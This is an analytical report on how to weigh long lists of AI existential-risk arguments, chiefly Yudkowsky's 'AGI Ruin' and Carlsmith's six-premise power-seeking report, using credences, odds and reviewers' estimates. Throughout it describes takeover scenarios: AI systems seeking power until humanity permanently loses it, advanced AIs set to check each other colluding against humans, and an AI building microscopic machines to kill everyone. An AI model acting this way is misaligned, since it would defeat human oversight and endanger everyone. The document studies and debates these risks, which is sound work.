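# How to Weigh a Long List of AI Risk Arguments When You Can Check Only Some of Them

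## The reader's problem and the probability it requires

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, or permanently take control of the future from humans, often come as a list. Some lists have dozens of numbered points, drawing on machine learning, evolutionary history, biochemistry and politics. Few readers know all of those fields. Most can test a handful of points and partly follow some others, but must accept or reject the rest without checking them. Working out how likely such a reader should think the catastrophe is takes reasoning about probability and evidence as much as knowledge of AI.

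More time helps less than one might expect. The physicist Michael Nielsen set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about the risk, but he recalls in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that it took several months of reading and conversation. Even then he offered only "a few observations". The researcher Katja Grace first heard the case for working on AI risk in 2008, was not convinced, and promised to think about it. She was still thinking about it years later, when she gave an update in her talk *Will AI end everything?* Meanwhile people choose careers, vote and give money, and in doing so they treat the risk as large or small, whether or not they have put a number on it.

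### A list of 43 points and a chain of six premises

This report uses two texts as examples throughout. The first is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried and failed several times to produce a well-organized version, and was publishing "a poorly organized list of individual rants" instead.

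The list has 43 numbered points. In points 1 to 9, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can avoid the problem, because developers must succeed on the first critical try, under a time limit, with a system powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous one. He thinks most of the danger comes from having only one try. Points 10 to 36 are technical and concern whether good behavior learned in safe conditions would carry over to dangerous ones, how to give a system the intended goals at all, how to see what it is thinking, and why certain safety schemes, such as playing AIs off against each other, would fail. In points 37 to 43, he argues that the people working on the problem have no plan and are making little real progress.

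Some of these points take much more work to check than others. Point 1 relies on AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. A reader can look that up in an hour. Point 23 relies partly on MIRI's failure to find a mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down. Checking that requires understanding the mathematics and having some idea of what MIRI tried. Checking point 38, on the field's lack of progress, requires knowing the field.

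Yudkowsky does not assign probabilities to his individual points. He claims overall that, with existing techniques, humanity is not on course to have even a substantial chance of anyone surviving. In point 41, he grants that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction. Since he already expects some errors, it is not obvious how much finding one bad point should count against the rest.

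The number 43 is also a poor guide to the strength of the case, because the same case can be made at very different lengths. The original text assumed that readers knew two ideas and referred those who didn't to other sources. The ideas were orthogonality, which holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid interference. A later edition from MIRI explains both, and it opens with a two-sentence version of the basic argument, which is that people will probably soon build AIs far smarter than themselves and that this seems very dangerous.

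*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), the other text, has a much tidier structure, with six premises that together lead to catastrophe by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He gives each premise a credence that assumes all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows the running product of these credences.

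| Premise, in plain words | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems. | 80% | 52% |
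| 3. Building such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
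| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically cuts the value of the futures still open to humanity. | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the complete defeat of humanity. The 65% for premise 1 came from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not defend, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. A reader who treats that premise as certain and keeps the other five numbers gets about 8%.

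Carlsmith did not want anyone to rely heavily on the 5%. His low and high estimates for the premises gave products of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also called the 5% a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the separate premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. He gave no deadline or list of premises for that probability.

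The same post says his team at Open Philanthropy had hoped that thoughtful people who did not trust the organization's staff could read its reports and either be persuaded or explain what was wrong. Others could at least "spot-check" them. The team knew that most of its audience would never engage in that depth. Spot-checking is the realistic option for most readers of either text, but it helps only those who know what a passed or failed check implies about the unchecked parts.

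Before choosing a number, the reader also has to decide which outcome it is the probability of. Two people who agree on every fact can still give different numbers if they have different outcomes in mind. In her talk, Grace separated human extinction from the loss of a good long-term future. Yudkowsky writes about everyone dying. Carlsmith's 5% covers a permanent loss of power that some or even all people might live through, and it leaves out catastrophes after 2070 and those in which humans misuse AI against other humans.

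### The probability needed

A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone with a credence of 20% in catastrophe by 2070 has a credence of 80% that there will be none. Both numbers are worth considering. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, commented on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented Carlsmith's draft. He observed that a 5% chance of catastrophe amounts to about 95% confidence that there will be none, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence".

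A prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before considering a particular argument or piece of evidence. A reader who thought catastrophe 10% likely before opening Yudkowsky's list has a prior of 10%. Odds express the same opinion as the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

Odds are easy to update on evidence. The reader multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the reader checks one of Yudkowsky's points and it holds up, and that such a point would hold up 60% of the time if catastrophe were coming and 20% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9 and the reader's credence rises from 10% to 25%. Even a clever point would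 leave the credence at 10% if it were equally likely to hold up either way, because the ratio would be 1.

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim assuming another is true. Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives is conditional on the systems being possible and affordable. The probability that both premises hold is therefore 65% times 80%, or 52%.

Two claims are independent if learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. Two fair coins are independent, so both land heads 50% × 50% = 25% of the time. Claims about AI are rarely independent. Suppose two claims are each 50% likely. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 25% and the chance that at least one is true is 75%. If they are either both true or both false, each of those chances is 50%. A reader who wrongly assumes independence will therefore estimate too low a probability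 if the conclusion needs both claims, and too high a probability if either one is enough.

### Four tempting answers

The natural way to assess a chain of premises is to multiply their probabilities. Bates did this with conditional probabilities in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on AI forecasts, and reached a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates put more weight on the spread of possible values than on that figure. He argued that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or more, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates acknowledged that this was a radical claim in a contest whose organizers had treated 7% to 35% as a plausible range. People who multiply correctly recognize that a conclusion that needs several premises cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. They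 also have to say which premise they doubt, so critics can examine it. But the method can go wrong in a known way, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

Others see many ways to fail. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares of MIRI, who posts as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that we survive only if the state of the world leaves room for a safe deployment, researchers solve the technical problem in time, and the organization that gets there first can tell a real solution from a fake one. Each of these requirements breaks down into others. Soares is right that removing one obstacle does little good if several others remain, and a reader who refutes one story about how AI could end badly has not refuted the rest. But his list, like Carlsmith's, makes an outcome look unlikely by giving many requirements for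 it, and the author chooses whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival.

Reducing the risk of one disaster can also raise the risk of another, which is why the essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several bad outcomes. Restricting access to powerful models might prevent some of them but make it more likely that a few people end up with too much power. The probabilities of two routes to disaster may then move in opposite directions as governments respond, so a reader cannot assess each route once and add up the results.

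A busy reader who wants to adopt an expert's probability has to decide whose, which is difficult when Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in about a year and Soares's is above 90%. Ignoring the experts would still be a mistake, because they have spent years on questions that the reader can give an evening, and they have seen objections the reader has not thought of. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, grants that experts' subjective judgment may be the best evidence available. Lohn adds that little empirical evidence supports that judgment, so the experts are often giving their best guesses, and recommends using other tools for handling uncertainty alongside a single probability.

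A reader who refuses to be moved by any of the arguments still has a credence. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named this habit of refusal in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained to him that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander agreed for a few hours, then decided that the skill would be terrible for most people to have. He could easily out-argue the average uneducated person, so that person would learn little about who was right from losing to him. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related position about governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe such estimates as speculation dressed up as quantification, though they accept that by the time concrete evidence arrives it may be too late. This caution protects people from being talked into things,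 and it is a fair response to numbers without a solid basis. But a reader who doesn't update is keeping their prior, which also came from somewhere. As Carlsmith observes, what people do will often amount to a bet about the future even if they never make a forecast.

### The order of work

These answers run from under 2% to over 90%, and much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how the points fit together. Multiplying probabilities suits points that the conclusion needs, while counting routes suits points that would each be enough alone. So the reader should sort the points into these two kinds before judging whether any is true. The reader should then choose what to check, because time is short and some points would change the reader's credence far more than others. The results are also evidence about the points the reader skipped, but the strength of that evidence depends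 on how the reader picked the sample.

Only then can the reader combine the points, starting with those that must all be true, then the separate routes and the supporting points. The next step is to use expert opinion for the parts the reader could not check. Using it earlier makes it easy to count the same argument twice, once on its merits and again because an expert believes it. Finally, the reader has to decide how much the remaining points, which they can neither verify nor refute, should change the final probability.

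## Sorting the points by how the conclusion depends on them

A reader can sort the points of an argument before knowing whether any of them is true. For each point, the reader supposes that it is false, leaves everything else as it was, and asks what happens to the conclusion. There are four possible results:

- The argument no longer gives any reason to believe the conclusion. The point is necessary.
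- One route to the conclusion is gone, but others remain. The point was sufficient alone.
- The conclusion becomes somewhat less likely. The point is supporting.
- Nothing changes. The point explains or repeats something else.

Sorting has to come first because the same points can give very different probabilities, depending on how the conclusion relies on them. Take five independent points, each 70% likely to be true. If the conclusion needs all five, its probability is 0.7^5, or about 17%. If any one of them is enough, the conclusion fails only when all five are false, which has a 0.2% chance, so its probability is 99.8%. Disproving one point lowers the 17% to zero, but lowers the 99.8% only to 99.2%.

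Most long arguments mix the two structures. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the usual argument to three steps: superhuman AI systems would probably be goal-directed, their goals would probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future. The argument needs all three steps, but either of two routes would be enough for the third. AI might destroy humanity quickly, or it might gather power and resources gradually until humans no longer mattered. If someone proved that AI could not destroy humanity quickly, the third step could still hold by the gradual route. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) has a similar structure. One of its claims is that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, and it lists several advantages, such as speed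 and mathematical ability, that it considers enough on their own to make this true.

The test can mislead in two ways. When two points support the conclusion in the same way, removing either one changes nothing, so a reader who tests them one at a time will wrongly dismiss both. The reader should therefore also try removing similar points together. The result also depends on exactly what the conclusion is. Carlsmith's second premise, that people have strong incentives to build the dangerous systems, is necessary for the scenario he describes but only supports the broader claim that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070, because somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity.

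### Ten of the 43 points

Yudkowsky concludes that, with existing techniques, humanity is not on course for a substantial chance of anyone surviving. The table shows the results of the test for ten of his points.

| Point, in plain words | If it is false | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI ability will not stop at the human level. | AI never becomes strong enough to overpower everyone. | Necessary |
| 3. Developers must succeed on the first critical try. | Developers can learn from their worst mistakes, though they still face a deadline. | Necessary for near-certain doom, supporting for a serious risk |
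| 7. No AI weak enough to be safe could stop others from building a dangerous one. | One way out opens. | Supporting |
| 10. Training on lethal behavior would kill the trainers, so good behavior must carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. | Point 11 still shows that good behavior must carry over. | Sufficient alone for that step |
| 11. Practicing the largest tasks a million times would cost too much, so good behavior must carry over from cheaper ones. | Point 10 still shows that good behavior must carry over. | Sufficient alone for that step |
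| 15. Abilities may grow quickly and break many safeguards at once. | Developers have more time to fix problems one by one. | Supporting |
| 25. Nobody knows what AI systems are thinking. | Little changes while point 26 is true. | Repeated, in effect |
| 26. Knowing that a weaker AI is planning murder would not show anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't. | Reading an AI's thoughts becomes a possible way out, if point 25 is false too. | Supporting |
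| 35. Advanced AIs set to check each other would cooperate against humans. | One way out opens. | Supporting |
| 39. Yudkowsky worked out these problems without anyone prompting him. | Almost nothing changes. | Explanatory |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A reader who thinks developers could fix anything given enough time would call point 15 necessary. Yudkowsky's text supports the split classification of point 3. He attributes most of the danger to having only one try, but adds that a deadline with unlimited safe retries would still be a terrible threat to humanity by historical standards.

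Points 7, 26 and 35 are all arguments that some proposed way out would fail, as are many others on the list. Yudkowsky explains that there are so many because people come to him with different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and each wants their own idea answered first. The points are therefore replies to different people rather than successive steps in a story.

The difference greatly changes the arithmetic. Suppose ten points each rule out one way out, and each is 70% likely to be true. A reader who treats them as a chain multiplies the ten probabilities and gets a 3% chance of catastrophe. But if point 35 is false, somebody would still have to adopt the scheme it rules out in time and make it work. If the chance of that is 10%, a way out that has a 30% chance of being open has only a 3% chance of saving everyone. Ten independent ways out of that kind would leave a 74% chance of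 catastrophe, assuming that nothing else could prevent it. Yudkowsky does need every one of these ways out to fail, so an error in any of the ten points could weaken his conclusion. How much it would do so depends on how promising that way out would be if his objection to it were wrong. For a reader who has high hopes for one of them, the point against it is close to necessary.

Points 25 and 26 show why similar points should be removed together. A critic has to refute both, because news that researchers had learned to read an AI's internal reasoning would contradict only point 25. In point 26, Yudkowsky argues that this knowledge would not be enough, since one company might refuse to run the dangerous system while another went ahead.

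The word "sufficient" in point 16 could also mislead someone sorting the list. Yudkowsky argues there that training a system hard on a goal does not make it pursue that goal in new conditions, and he calls this sufficient on its own. He means that this problem is enough to defeat whole categories of safety proposals, but it would not be enough by itself to kill everyone.

You can compare your sorting with other people's reorganizations of the list. MIRI's later edition keeps the numbers on points 1 to 36, but reduces points 37 to 43 to a few unnumbered paragraphs and drops point 39. The editors may have cut that point for its tone, but the technical argument reads the same without it. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* regroups the points under four questions: why anyone has to solve the problem, why it is hard, what is wrong with the proposed techniques, and what state the field is in. It moves the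 single try and the deadline from the opening group to the reasons the problem is hard. So the original numbering doesn't show which points depend on which.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which the 2022 list took for granted, are both necessary. If intelligence brought good goals with it, a very capable AI would be safe without any special effort. If most goals gave an AI no reason to gain resources or avoid interference, an AI with strange goals might leave people alone. Neither idea is numbered, so a reader could check all 43 points and never examine them. Both are contested. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to establish instrumental convergence, including a 2015 model that Soares co-wrote. If Thorstad is right, those results don't prove instrumental convergence, but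 it could still be true. It would also still count as necessary, because that depends on what would follow if it were false.

Grace's post shows a way to find other missing premises. She lists gaps in the three-step argument and, for most of them, describes what the world might look like if the gap mattered. In these worlds, something close to the stated steps can be true without leading to catastrophe. Whatever keeps such a world safe points to a premise that the argument needed but left out.

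In one of Grace's worlds, AI systems try to make Walmart profitable or help the Democrats win an election. They plan and forecast, but they never try to seize the world's resources, because they behave like someone with that job rather than pursuing the goal by any means. So the argument needs a further premise, that the kind of goal-directedness companies want makes most goals dangerous. In another world, the goals of AI systems differ from human goals by about as much as people's goals differ from each other's. The missing premise there is that training will produce goals further from human ones than people could tolerate. Grace doubts this premise. She observes that systems trained on many faces almost never leave out the nose, a mistake a child makes when drawing a face from memory.

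In a third hypothetical world, an AI tries to maximize Amazon's market share, broadly within the law. People buy too much, but murdering everyone never looks like the best strategy. Grace compares this with her own wish for a good romance. Controlling the universe might help her get one, but taking it over is extremely hard. The argument therefore works only if takeover is so much easier for AI than for humans that it becomes worthwhile for ordinary goals.

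Grace also tries replacing "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that do not match humanity's, and they can do things no individual can. Most of the reasoning carries over, yet few people expect corporations to end the world. One could reply that corporations consist of humans, or that they are not intelligent or coherent enough. Grace accepts that these may be good replies, but then the original argument has to include these differences as premises, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

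A missing premise may turn out to be well supported once somebody states it. In a comment on Soares's post about the many things that must go right, titotal objected that Soares had assumed an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. Bensinger replied with reasons for the assumption, including that evolution never selected human brains for science and that Go programs went from first beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. Those reasons may or may not be enough, but readers can examine them.

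A critic using this method can always imagine one more harmless world, so each imagined world needs a probability, just as each stated point does. Grace thinks enough of the gaps she identifies might resolve in the dangerous direction to make the risk a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could find catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Which outcome gets the chain

Carlsmith's six premises describe a way for things to go wrong, so multiplying their probabilities gives a probability of catastrophe. Soares would instead multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observes that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about every step of a six-step argument will push the probability of its conclusion toward 1 in 64, whatever the conclusion is. As an example of an argument for survival,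 he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that is competent about safety. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is 22.5%. He chose those numbers as an illustration and did not hold them himself.

Carlsmith's premises are together enough for catastrophe, but catastrophe does not need all of them, so his 5% is a minimum probability of catastrophe. Soares's example lists three things that survival supposedly needs, so its 22.5% is a maximum probability of survival, which makes the minimum for catastrophe 77.5%. That minimum holds only if survival does need all three. Carlsmith replied that the probability of this should clearly be below 100%, since people might survive with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity always survived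 when all three requirements were met and had a 50% chance otherwise, its total chance of survival would be 61%.

Carlsmith's minimum raises the opposite question of how much risk of catastrophe lies outside his chain. His report mentions systems released by accident, systems built without strong incentives, and systems that seek power but lack some of the properties in his definition. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. Soares suspects that the style of argument has lowered the estimate by much more than that.

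The two framings must agree if their branches cover every possibility and all the probabilities come from one consistent set of beliefs. The shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix shows this. It gives a 65% chance that the dangerous systems are possible by 2070, a 35% chance that safe ones are then much harder to build, and a 20% chance that the unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe, which multiply to about 5%. Catastrophe doesn't happen if the systems aren't possible by then (35%), if they are possible but safe ones aren't much harder to build (65% × 65%, or 42%), or if safe ones are much harder to build but the unsafe ones don't cause a catastrophe (65% × 35% × 80%, or 18%). These add up to about 95%.

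The two results match automatically because the second calculation uses the same three judgments as the first, so the match did not reassure Soares. He wanted Carlsmith to build a separate chain for survival, with its own requirements, and then explain any difference between the two results. Carlsmith, however, had written the positive version to help readers who feel that a skeptical person should give every claim a low probability.

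People's judgments are rarely consistent enough for the framings to give the same answer without such work. Soares put his own numbers into Carlsmith's three-premise version and got 77%. He then put quick numbers into the six-premise version of the same argument and got 69%. He thought both were too low.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a related complaint. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to focus on whether particular systems would cause a disaster, which makes it easy to forget how many developers would have to behave safely. Lifland wanted to ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will release an AI that takes over, much as board game players often aim for a position from which they are likely to win. For example, leading developers might agree to slow down and use less dangerous AI to watch for violations. Carlsmith agreed that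 the question matters, but he worried that asking how to reach a good future would bring in misuse, unrelated disasters and merely mediocre outcomes. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are ideal.

Lifland's version also shows a limitation of any estimate with a cutoff date. Carlsmith's calculation counts a world that reaches 2070 without a catastrophe as a success even if the danger is still growing, while Lifland's would not.

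Still, framing explains less of the disagreement than the argument about it might suggest. Carlsmith, Lifland and Soares all assigned probabilities to the same six premises, and they got overall estimates of 5%, 30% and 69%. They gave 40%, 80% and 95% to the fifth premise, that power-seeking causing $1 trillion of damage would grow until humanity lost power. Soares thinks few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy for this and was considering a revision. Most of the gap looks like disagreement about how AI and institutions will behave, though Soares could say that the six-step format made the other two too cautious at each step.

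Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are more conjunctive than others. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them has several separate conditions, however one words it. Soares agreed, but disagreed about which kind of argument this one is. A reader can check this by writing out both chains and applying the test to every item. For the survival chain, the test is whether humanity would really be lost without that item.

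### Whether length weakens an argument

Yudkowsky's conclusion does not require all 43 of his points to be true, and he already concedes that some of his analysis is mistaken. Some readers distrust a long argument because each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. They are right about the text as a whole. If the points were independent and each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be 11%.

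Adding a point to the list lowers the probability of the conclusion only if the point is a new condition that the conclusion requires. New favorable evidence raises the probability. A new route to the conclusion also raises it, unless the route overlaps completely with an earlier one, in which case the probability stays the same. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* assumes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and looks for scenarios that could have led there. Such a list gets stronger as it gets longer, provided the scenarios are plausible.

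Splitting one premise into two should not change the overall probability. A premise with a probability of 40% can become one at 80% followed by another at 50%, and the product is still 40%. One bias in multiplying is that people split a premise without raising the separate probabilities to match, which makes the product too low.

Soares's survival list shows another reason why length can matter less than it seems to. He gives more than a dozen requirements, but admits that they are correlated and that some can substitute for others, as when a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination between countries. He thinks the requirements are connected mainly by how competent humanity will be. Adding more problems could not push his probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

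It is more reasonable to be suspicious of a long argument when the story requires the added details. Carlsmith had this suspicion about his own argument, which seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he expected such specific visions of the future to be wrong in general. The deletion test separates required details from illustrations. Yudkowsky describes an AI that orders proteins by email and has them assembled into microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. If such machines were impossible, that story would be false, but he offers it only as a lower bound on what a superior intelligence could do. Point 2 would still hold if an AI could overpower humanity in any other way without relying on human infrastructure.

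Carlsmith warns that compressing a case into very few premises can also hide conditions. MIRI's two-sentence version claims that building AIs far smarter than people seems very dangerous. That claim includes the conditions that it is difficult to give an AI the intended goals, that such an AI could defeat humanity, and that every attempt to prevent this would fail. A reader who assigns the claim a probability has to judge all three together, with less help than the long list provides.

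## Choosing which points to check, and checking them

A reader with a free weekend can check three or four points properly. The best ones to pick are those where informed people differ widely, where the answer would change the conclusion a lot, and where a weekend is long enough to make progress.

When a conclusion needs every premise, halving the probability of any premise halves the product of their probabilities, whether the drop is from 90% to 45% or from 10% to 5%. A reader can therefore compare premises by the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, which reflects both how much people disagree and how much the disagreement matters. If estimates for one premise run from 45% to 90% and estimates for another run from 2% to 20%, the first range is much wider in percentage points, but settling that premise can change the final answer by a factor of two at most, while settling the second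 can change it by a factor of ten.

The reader also has to guess how likely a weekend's work is to settle the question. It helps to count the ratio in doublings. An eightfold spread is three doublings, so a 10% chance of settling it is worth 0.3 doublings on average. A twofold spread is one doubling, but an 80% chance of settling it is worth 0.8. These guesses will be rough, but making them helps people avoid spending all their time on the most important question when nobody can answer it.

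### What twelve reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the draft of Carlsmith's report, and twelve of the reviews it published include probabilities. These are easier to compare than most such estimates because the reviewers all read the same text and estimated the same outcome. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from David Thorstad, the critic of the power-seeking theorems, to above 77%, from Soares.

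The table shows the range for each premise. The last two columns leave out Thorstad and an anonymous computer scientist whose total was below 0.001%. Some reviewers skipped a premise, and Soares used a different format, so the table includes only his answer to premise 1 and his total.

| Premise | All twelve | High ÷ low | Without the two extreme skeptics | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous systems become possible by 2070 | 10% to above 99% | 10 | 10% to 90% | 9 |
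| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 20% to 90% | 4.5 | 50% to 90% | 1.8 |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 0.1% to 80% | 800 | 15% to 80% | 5.3 |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 10% to 95% | 9.5 | 10% to 95% | 9.5 |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 0.5% or less to 95% | 190 or more | 20% to 95% | 4.8 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | below 0.1% to 98% | 980 or more | 50% to 98% | 2.0 |
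| Total | 0.00002% to above 77% | about 4 million | 0.4% to above 77% | about 190 |

Among all the reviewers, disagreement is greatest on premises 6, 3 and 5, but one or two people account for nearly all of that disagreement. Thorstad's answers to premises 3 and 5 are enough to make his total 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. The computer scientist may have misread premise 6, and may have meant above 0.99% when answering "above 99%" for premise 1.

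Leaving out the two skeptics moves premises 4 and 1 to the top, but those rankings also depend on single answers. An anonymous software engineer gave premise 4 a probability of 10%, and without that answer the ratio falls from 9.5 to 2.4. The philosopher David Wallace gave premise 1 a probability of 10%, and without his answer the ratio falls from 9 to 3.6. Premises 3 and 5 divide the reviewers considerably with or without the skeptics, so they are better candidates for checking. Thorstad could still be right, and his reasons are worth reading. He wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that people would lose power permanently.

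Several modest disagreements can change an estimate as much as one large one. Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith on premises 2, 3 and 4, but gave 25% instead of 65% to premise 1, 20% instead of 40% to premise 5, and 50% instead of 95% to premise 6. Together, those differences lowered the overall estimate from 5% to 0.5%.

Premise 1 is no longer worth spending the weekend on, because events have largely tested it. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and some worked on hacking exercises for more than a day without help. Strategy and persuasion are less settled, but a probability of 10% by 2070 is very hard to defend. If premise 1 becomes certain and the other answers stay the same, Wallace's total rises from 2% to about 17%, and Aschenbrenner's rises from 0.5% to about 2%. The remaining difference, a factor of eight, comes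 entirely from the other premises.

Some reviewers also discussed whether smaller disasters, often called warning shots, would come first and make people fix the problem. This question isn't one of the six premises, so a reader who looked only at the numbers would miss it, but the answer affects both premise 4 and premise 5. The AI researcher Neel Nanda wanted Carlsmith to treat warning shots separately. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought that much of other people's optimism depended on them, and that there were many ways not to get suitable ones. The software engineer who gave premise 4 only 10% was optimistic about them.

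### Targeted checks and random checks

Checking the most important disputed points is the quickest way to improve an estimate of the risk, but it is a poor test of the author. Points are often disputed because they are hard, so even a careful author will be wrong about them more often than about points everyone accepts. A reader who wants to know how reliable Yudkowsky is across the whole list should use a random number generator to choose which of the 43 points to check, before reading them. This will waste some time, since the generator may well pick a point like 39, which hardly affects the conclusion.

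Critics' replies can help a reader choose which points to check, but they are a poor basis for judging the author's overall reliability. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He gives a long list of agreements, then a long list of disagreements, most of which he says he states without argument. Someone who checked only the points Christiano rejected would badly underestimate the rest.

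One reasonable split is three quarters of the time on targeted checks and the rest on two or three random ones, with the results recorded separately because only the random checks give a fair estimate of how well the unchecked points would hold up if checked.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) is the closest thing to a table of reviewers for Yudkowsky's list. Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recorded whether they agreed with each point. They agreed most with nine points, including numbers 1 and 16. They disagreed most with four, including number 6, in which Yudkowsky argues that someone must use AGI for a single powerful act that stops others from building dangerous AGI. They were most divided over 16 points, such as whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI.

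Points 1 and 16 may still be worth checking despite these results. The team noticed that people often agreed with a point as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, and concluded that it should have asked for two separate scores. A reader can likewise ask first whether a point is true as written, and then whether the version that the conclusion needs is true. Informed people disagree much more about the second question.

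The three checks below are targeted. Point 1 is necessary for the conclusion, and recent evidence has made it quick to check. Point 16 bears on Carlsmith's premise 3, and point 3 bears on his premise 5 and on warning shots.

### Point 1: AI ability will not stop at the human level

Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* that AGI "will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed". It helps to decide what would count against this claim before looking for evidence. The clearest evidence against it would be AI systems that improved quickly while they had human work to learn from, then stalled near the level of the best people.

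Mathematics is a good place to look, because an open problem is one that no person has solved. In mid-2025, the best AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best high school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by late 2026 they were superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

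The results that OpenAI released on October 6 are even more useful for this check because they show how many problems the model was given. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave its model about 4,000 major problems that human mathematicians had not solved, and got results on 372 (9%). Of these results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs.

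The models drew on human ideas but also went beyond them. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment from the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognized a favorite trick of his, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two very different problems. He also called those solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. Mathematicians build on each other's tricks too, so using a known trick doesn't show that the models were only recombining human ideas.

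A better objection is that mathematics, like Go, has clear right answers. Software can check many proofs, and 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. A system can practice millions of times with that kind of automatic checking, which isn't available for winning a war or persuading a parliament. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the pseudonymous writer lc argues that when companies pay to train one skill, such as software development, that skill improves much faster than everything else. A commenter replied that each new generation of models has still improved across many tasks, and that models trained to be good software engineers also became good lawyers.

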